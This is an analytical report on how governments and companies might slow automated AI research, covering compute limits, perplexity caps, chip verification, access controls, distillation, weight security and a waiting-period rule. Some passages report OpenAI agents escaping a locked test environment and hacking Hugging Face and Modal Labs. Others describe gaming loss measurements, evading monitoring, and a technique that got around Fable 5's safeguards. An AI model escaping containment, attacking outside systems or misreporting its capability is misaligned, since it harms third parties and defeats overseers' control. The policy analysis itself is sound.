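*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, suggests that the scale of experiments matters a great deal. They found that small models have gained much less from better algorithms than large ones, mainly because of one change. Around 2017 researchers began to replace the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer, which compares many tokens at once. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so someone who tested it only on a very small model might have seen a modest gain and not pursued it.

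Scher cites the Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer on the opposite problem, that many ideas do well in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. Both problems are reasons to test at several sizes, but researchers may not need frontier-scale runs to notice a promising idea. Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's growing advantage by extrapolating from a series of fairly small experiments. According to Sastry and colleagues, the transformer's inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had available.

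A ban on large runs would therefore probably still let researchers find new methods, but they would be less sure which ones work. They could accumulate half-tested ideas, and if the ban ended or somebody broke it, the next large model might improve on its predecessor by much more than usual.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Automation could provide far more research labour than any company can hire. The value of this labour depends on whether it can replace experiments or only helps in combination with them. Economists describe such trade-offs with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

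*Y* = (*a* · *K*ʳ + (1 − *a*) · *L*ʳ)^(1/*r*), with *r* = 1 − 1/*σ*

Here *Y* is research output, *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour and *a* is the weight on compute. The elasticity *σ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. When *σ* is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output, but when it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a lack of the other.

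With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1 and the formula simplifies to *Y* = 2*KL* / (*K* + *L*). If labour and compute both start at 1, output is 1. As labour grows without limit, *K* becomes negligible next to *L* in the denominator, and output approaches 2*K*. Unlimited researchers would only double the pace, because they would spend their time waiting for experiments. The table contrasts this with an elasticity of 2:

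| Research labour | Compute for experiments | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | Output if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | Unlimited |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 29 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 27 |

The last two rows matter most for a control on compute. With a hundred times the labour, removing 90% of the compute for experiments cuts output by 90% in one case and by only 12% in the other.

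Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the real elasticity in 2025. They collected figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, and examined how the companies' mix of staff and chips changed with their relative cost. Their first model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which means that researchers can easily replace compute. Their second model measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of a frontier model. It gave about −0.1, effectively zero, which means that extra researchers are useless without extra compute. The data cannot show which model is right, because that depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models.

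Tom Davidson of Forethought Research had argued a few months earlier that compute bottlenecks would probably not stop an acceleration until a late stage. He thinks that abundant AI researchers would design better experiments, abandon failing ones sooner and learn more from small models. He also points out that frontier models have grown so quickly that companies can run fewer experiments near the frontier than they used to, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good but not decisive evidence against the second estimate. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the apparent improvement in algorithms came from training larger models, and a cap on compute would have prevented that part.

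Labour and compute are separate inputs in this dispute, but automated researchers also need chips. In a CES function, halving both inputs halves the output, whatever the elasticity. A limit on all the chips a project may use would therefore slow the project even if labour can easily replace experiments. The effect would fade, though, because running a model takes less computing power every year, so the same chips could support more and more research labour. This could at most double the pace from the starting point in the table if the elasticity is 0.5, but there is no ceiling if it is 2. A high elasticity would weaken a rule much more if the rule restricted only experiments and large training runs, and not the computing power used to run automated researchers.

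### Thresholds for training runs

Existing laws use compute more simply, by setting a threshold for the amount used to train a single model. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks above 10²⁵ FLOP. These thresholds determine which developers have to assess and report risks, and neither law forbids large training runs.

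On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and that it had not covered the incident in July when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to a Chinese news story, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic supported 10²⁶ as a starting point in California but has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they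 do.

Anthropic's largest models may still be above 10²⁶. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports that the disclosed figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. A commenter points out that "most" does not rule out Mythos and Fable having used more.

backslashN also worries about what the disclosure means for international agreements. One proposal, called Plan A, assumed that it would be safe to publish new algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller clusters that nobody watches could soon be big enough. The danger is not immediate at 10²⁶ FLOP, which still takes a very large data centre. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only about 240 H100s for four months, and algorithmic progress keeps reducing what any given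 capability requires.

Thresholds have a more basic problem when the aim is to limit research, because they apply to single runs. A laboratory could do 100,000 experiments of 10²¹ FLOP each, a total of 10²⁶, without approaching the threshold in any of them. Epoch AI has estimated that only a minority of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models. The agents' own use of chips is not training, so a training threshold does not count it. Officials can therefore use a training threshold to decide which companies to examine, but it is a poor measure of how much research those companies do. McCandlish agrees that compute remains an important basis for AI research, but wants regulators to look beyond the size of single runs to what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

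### Limiting how well a model predicts text

OpenAI has proposed limiting a result of research instead of an input. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards the training of better predictors as the main source of progress in AI. The usual formula is

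log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the *n* tokens that actually came next. A lower score is better. A log-perplexity of 0.7 means a perplexity of e^0.7, or about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Pretraining loss is essentially the same measure.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it also reflects better algorithms. It would register progress whether people or AI systems had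 done the research.

Progress on this measure has been very fast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the scores OpenAI had published for 13 models on text from its own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, models would pass from 0.70 to 0.68 in less than seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the older rate. Developers who began negotiating safeguards only when they reached the window would have very little time.

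In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own scores in response, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, describes them.

Loss misses what a model learns after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. These comparisons are imperfect because Anthropic tested the models under different conditions and the two companies measure loss on different text. But OpenAI's own scores for perplexity, which is calculated from loss, support the point. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity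 As Measure of Intelligence* that these scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit based on perplexity would have missed almost all of the progress between them.

Companies could also evade the limit easily. Kaplan thinks a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable.

His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that behaves in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

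Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the top line of the formula comes to 140 for both. If one divides the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, they score 0.70 and 0.56. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, but the companies would still need a shared text that none of them had trained on.

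OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed the limit. Kaplan would add three measurements to pretraining loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. Limits based on all four would be much harder to evade than a limit on pretraining loss alone, but the acceleration of research is hard to measure, as METR's wide range for Anthropic showed.

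A limit on capability would not directly limit research, even if capability could be measured perfectly. A company just below the limit could keep its agents working on better methods, then use all of those methods as soon as the limit was raised.

### What inspectors could learn from the chips

Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry of AI chips. If manufacturers recorded every chip at the factory and owners reported every sale, inspectors could compare the list with what they found in data centres. The registry would show who owned how much compute and whether chips had gone missing, but not what the chips were used for. It would also have gaps from the start, because smugglers have already moved many chips.

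Workload attestation means producing evidence of what a chip has done, in a form that outsiders can check. Yonadav Shavit, for example, proposed in 2023 that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training. The developer would hand over records of the run, and inspectors would rerun a few short stretches to check whether one snapshot led to the next. This could confirm that a declared run used the declared code and data. To show that the chips had done nothing else, the records would have to account for all their time.

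Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking a ban on some kinds of AI research. Eight are for finding secret projects, 12 for monitoring declared organisations and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. The other five check how declared chips are used:

| Check | What it could show | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code of training runs | The runs use no new methods that matter for frontier AI | Training in secret data centres | AI tools for reviewing code exist, but inspectors need proof that they saw the right code |
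| Scan what models read and write | Agents on these chips are not doing forbidden research | Disguised requests | Companies already scan for misuse, but struggle to prove to outsiders that they scan everything |
| Review training data | The model learned from permitted data | Improvements that the rules fail to define | Methods for proving which data a model used need more research |
| Classify activity by power draw, memory use and user | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Whether the work is research | Cloud companies detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining in a similar way |
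| Let chips run only approved models | No model known to be capable of the research is running | Hidden abilities in approved models | The closest precedent, copy protection for digital media, has a poor record |

Automated research makes the fourth check less useful. An agreement might allow companies to keep serving existing models but forbid new training, and power draw could help inspectors tell the two apart. But an agent that thinks up algorithms and writes code for experiments also runs on an existing model. To detect its research, inspectors would have to scan what it wrote, and such filters raise false alarms and people can disguise the text to evade them.

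The first check is more promising because it targets the large training run. A secret group might develop a method on a few servers, but it would need far more chips to train a frontier model with it, and inspectors would probably be monitoring most clusters large enough for that. They could recognise the new method in the training code. Scher considers this especially valuable, although it fails if the group has its own large data centre.

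None of the five checks can reveal a data centre that inspectors don't know about, which Scher considers the hardest problem. According to the paper, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are likely to be the best at finding secret projects. Governments could use both now, whereas chip-use checks first need substantial research. Human researchers are fairly easy to watch. Scher thinks at most tens of thousands of people could plausibly advance the frontier, and guesses that a credible legal ban would reduce the total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If AI systems did all the research, compute would be the only essential input left. But a project would need hardly any of those people, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers, and inspectors would lose one of their best ways of finding the compute.

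Checks inside companies that cooperate are closer to being used. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how it allocates its compute and promises to give outside evaluators access to internal data. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more detailed system in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would record who used each chip-hour, for what and with which model. People and AI would then classify the work as capabilities research or something else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

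Such a system could show how much of a company's declared compute goes into making models more capable. Dean and Larsen admit that a determined company could evade their basic version by mislabeling its research or doing it on somebody else's chips. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

Rules based on these figures would also have to account for growth. In one of Dean and Larsen's invented examples, capabilities research uses 64% of a company's compute, and in another, with a slowdown in force, it uses 20%. That change would cut research compute by about two thirds. But if the company's total compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, 20% of the new total would match the original amount of research compute within about ten months.

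## Could access to the strongest models serve as the control point?

A laboratory with plenty of chips still needs a model that can do research. In late 2026 only a few models were any good at it, and a handful of American companies owned the best ones. If weaker models can't do the work, whoever controls access to the strong ones could keep a laboratory out of automated AI research without restricting its chips.

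There are three gates at which someone could make that decision:

| Gate | Who controls it | What closing it would prevent | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer access | The developer, or a government that gives it orders | Outsiders using the model for research | False identities, distillation, comparable models |
| Possession of the weights (the model's learned parameters) | The developer's security staff | Outsiders running their own unsupervised copy | Theft, or another developer publishing similar weights |
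| Internal use | The developer's managers | The developer using the model to build its successor | Research that managers label as something else |

A developer can cut off a customer's access to a model in seconds, but nobody can recall the model's weights once someone has copied them. The developer's managers could stop internal use just as quickly, though outsiders would struggle to confirm that they had.

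### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government tried to control who could use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Another law firm, HSF Kramer, reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans.

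The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

On 26 June a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. This first group of partners consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often.

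The order was very effective at cutting off access. One letter stopped all customer use of two frontier models within hours, whereas chip controls take months or years to have an effect. But it worked badly as a way to block only some users, because Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities. The company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data, which could make a similar order easier to apply. Nationality is still a crude test, because it would exclude a Canadian working on AI safety in San Francisco and admit an American who resold access to anyone who paid.

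Anthropic also found that the order had withheld very little. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, although all three are less capable than Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Kimi matters most because no American order to Anthropic affects it. On this evidence, the control would have failed the government's own test of foreign availability.

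Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it tested only the behaviour in the Amazon report. Officials reportedly feared that the same method could unlock the model's full hacking ability. The finding shows that the published evidence for the order was weak, but an unguarded Fable 5 could still be more dangerous than Kimi. The finding also may not apply to AI research, where open models are further behind and a similar order would withhold more capability.

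### Was the order legal?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also allow the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

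Both grounds are open to challenge. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter named no such item. The department had also never treated use over the internet as an export. Three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, conclude that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no source code or technical knowledge. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which implies that the department lacked that power. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner.

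Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported hacking skills gave the government a factual basis for concern. The legal technology company Legion sued after its Canadian staff lost access, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order before these questions were settled. The November rule on rented chips avoids part of the problem because it requires a licence for the hardware, not for the customer's use of it.

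The order had an effect despite its doubtful legal basis. On 2 June the president had set up a voluntary scheme in which the government could review advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly stated that it created no licensing requirement. Anthropic gave the government an early look at its models and still received the letter. Later in June OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary such a review can be when refusing might lead to a sudden export control. The government could now influence who gets frontier models without a new law, but companies could not predict when it would use this power.

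### Vetted access

Vetted access is a gentler way to control who uses a model. The developer gives a powerful version to organisations it has checked and a restricted version, or nothing, to everyone else. Anthropic began doing this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Mythos 5 replaced the preview in June. Anthropic also planned to let some biologists use Fable 5 without its biology safeguards but with its hacking safeguards still in place.

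Selective release works, at least for a while. Mythos-level models stayed within a small group for about two months, and defenders used that time to secure important software. Anthropic then released the same underlying model to everyone with classifiers in front of it. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks.

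Vetting reduces misuse more reliably than it keeps out spies. Suppose 100 approved organisations have 50 users each, and each user has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of their account. The chance that at least one of the 5,000 users loses control of their account that year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. But the developer can watch for unusual activity and close the account. Anthropic keeps records of all use of its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

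Choosing whom to trust with access would be much harder for automated AI research than for computer security. The people who maintain an operating system are clearly different from those who want to break into it. In AI research, the organisations best able to use a strong model are rival laboratories, the same ones a government would most want to slow down. Academic and safety researchers would be more obvious candidates, but they use many of the same methods as those laboratories. A government that chose who gets access would also be deciding which companies could compete at the frontier.

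### Distillation, theft and substitutes

A company that can't get a model's weights can still distill the model by training another one on its answers. DeepSeek showed how well this can work in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own reasoning model, to make much smaller models considerably better at mathematics and programming.

Price does little to stop a developer from training a student model on a stronger model's short answers. Fable 5 cost $50 per million tokens of output at launch. At that price, 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $200,000. Research ability might be much more expensive to copy, because the examples would be long projects with many experiments. At five million tokens per project, $200,000 would buy only 800 projects, and 800,000 would cost $200 million. Nobody has published how many projects a student model would need.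 The developer would also need chips to train the student and to do research with it afterwards.

Anthropic says it has detected large-scale attempts to distill Claude to train competing models in authoritarian countries, and fears that such models could reach the public without safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers screen for distillation requests, but a distiller can spread them over many accounts, and an honest customer may also want thousands of worked answers. The classifiers will probably make distillation slower and more expensive but not stop it.

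Theft of the weights is worse, because the thief gets the whole model, without filters, records or any way for the owner to switch it off. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At a megabyte per second, a thief would need nearly 13 days to copy a model the size of Amazon's Ergo (about 1.1 terabytes), which gives guards some chance to notice. At 10 kilobytes per second it would take three and a half years. But a company that serves its customers from more data centres has more copies to protect.

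Even a leading developer has not finished this work. In November Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The count doesn't show how many of these issues were serious, but it suggests that the company's earlier defences had many weaknesses.

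American export law no longer has a specific control on weights. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule had included one for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the rule of November 2026 removed it, as Morrison Foerster notes. The control would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026 anyway, but the government's choices are still hard to reconcile. In June it tried to stop foreigners from querying a model, although a company can cut off that access at any time, and in November it repealed the control on sending weights abroad, which nobody can undo once it happens. Commerce could presumably still send a company another "is informed" letter about its weights.

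Security and export controls matter little if a comparable model is free to download. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by only months. In July 2026, supporters of open weights published an open letter that appealed to the tradition of learning from and building on existing technologies. In its reply, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Without such a ban, restricting customers' access to the strongest models could delay outsiders' research by roughly the time open models take to catch up.

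### Use inside the companies

Customers do only part of the research that these models make possible. The developers use their own models first and most intensively, often in versions that nobody else has seen. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software (Fortune (2026)). Its report, *When AI builds itself*, says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running well-specified experiments but is much weaker at choosing goals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls this report arguably more important than the access order that followed eight days later.

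Controls on customers do not cover a developer's own AI research. Anthropic's limits on using Fable 5 for AI development did not apply to Anthropic. The order of 12 June did cover the company's foreign employees, but on the basis of their nationality rather than their work. Models may also endanger people outside a company who cannot use them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from a locked test environment, and they also hacked another company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

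Controlling customers more tightly could speed up internal research, because chips that no longer serve customers are free for experiments. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow for other reasons too. He points out that a public release needs filters, legal work and extra training, none of which helps the company build its next model. As research accelerates, the same gap in months will also mean a larger gap in ability. The incentives he describes are real, but a company still needs revenue to pay for its chips, which is a strong reason to keep releasing models.

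### A waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule for AI companies' internal use of their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he argues that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that companies should slow down. His outline for a law has five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and thresholds that a company may not cross without adequate safety and security.

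The speed limit is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable frontier model, a developer could not use it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment for its own models that advance the frontier. Work on safety and security is exempt, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan (Parekh, 2026).

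Research doesn't stop during the wait, because the company can keep using its previous model. Suppose the old model lets it do *s*₁ units of research a day and the new one *s*₂, and that the next model needs *W* units. Without a wait this takes *W* / *s*₂ days. With a wait of *w* days, the company does *s*₁ · *w* units at the old speed and the rest at the new speed, so it finishes later by

delay = *w* · (1 − *s*₁ / *s*₂)

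as long as the next model takes longer than *w* days to build. The delay for each new model is then:

| New model's research speed compared with the old one's | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

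A waiting period therefore has little downside while models improve gradually, and it has the most effect when one improves suddenly, which is when people would most want time to examine it. With a 60-day wait, the cycle of one model helping to build a better one could also repeat at most about six times a year. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

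The total delay would probably be short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might accelerate. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped in his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), that pacing might gain a year or two. The exact figures depend on a speculative forecast, but the delays are short because the previous AI model is only slightly worse than the new one. In Amodei's defence, the wait is one of five measures, and the agency could make it longer.

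Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the 14-day version is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for Anthropic to lose control, so the waits would add 84 days. He concedes that even this is generous because it assumes no progress during the waits. If each generation doubled the speed of research, the total would be 42 days by the formula above. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do.

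Patel supports the waiting period but would also bar a company from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. He argues that a model too dangerous for customers is certainly too dangerous to build the next one, and that public use would reveal problems its developer had missed. A company could then not restrict customer access while expanding internal use. But the rule would encourage companies to release dangerous models sooner. It would also give outsiders a model to distill, although Patel would accept public versions that refuse to do frontier research.

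Any version of the rule must define a "significantly" more capable model. A company could train a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and say that none qualified. It could also call its capabilities research safety work. Inspectors would need to see which model did which job, and Amodei's plan would give evaluators that role. They would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do. Anthropic already has outside evaluators with such access, but the arrangement is voluntary and Anthropic can end it at any time.

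### Who would set the pace?

The companies' staff called for a slower pace before any bill did. Their open letter to the US government, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 28 July, including Amodei's (SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026)). It asked only for help in building the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It did not specify who would decide when a slowdown was necessary.

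Each company would be safer if they all slowed down, but one that slows down alone may fall behind. This explains why Anthropic has adopted 14 days while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 for everybody. He calls even a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law could remove the problem within the United States, but it would not bind China. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If the 60-day rule set American companies back about four months, as Gould and Bostock estimate, and Chinese companies did not wait, it would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead.

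People who want a longer slowdown draw the opposite conclusion from the same problem. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations, and resume it only if the negotiations failed.

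David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies obtain for their own benefit. He reasons that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while the many businesses with small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In September he had told the companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to, and argued for holding them accountable through product liability instead of an approval system (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

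The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. According to Parekh, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small custom models would be exempt. A waiting period also hurts the leader most, because its best model sits idle while competitors catch up. But audits and resident evaluators would burden a new company approaching the frontier, and established companies would have the most influence over where the thresholds are set. Liability would avoid these problems, but courts can award damages only after something has gone wrong, and no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

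In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, objects mainly to who is proposing the rules. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. So far the industry largely does regulate itself. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and two months later VandeHei and Allen found that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.
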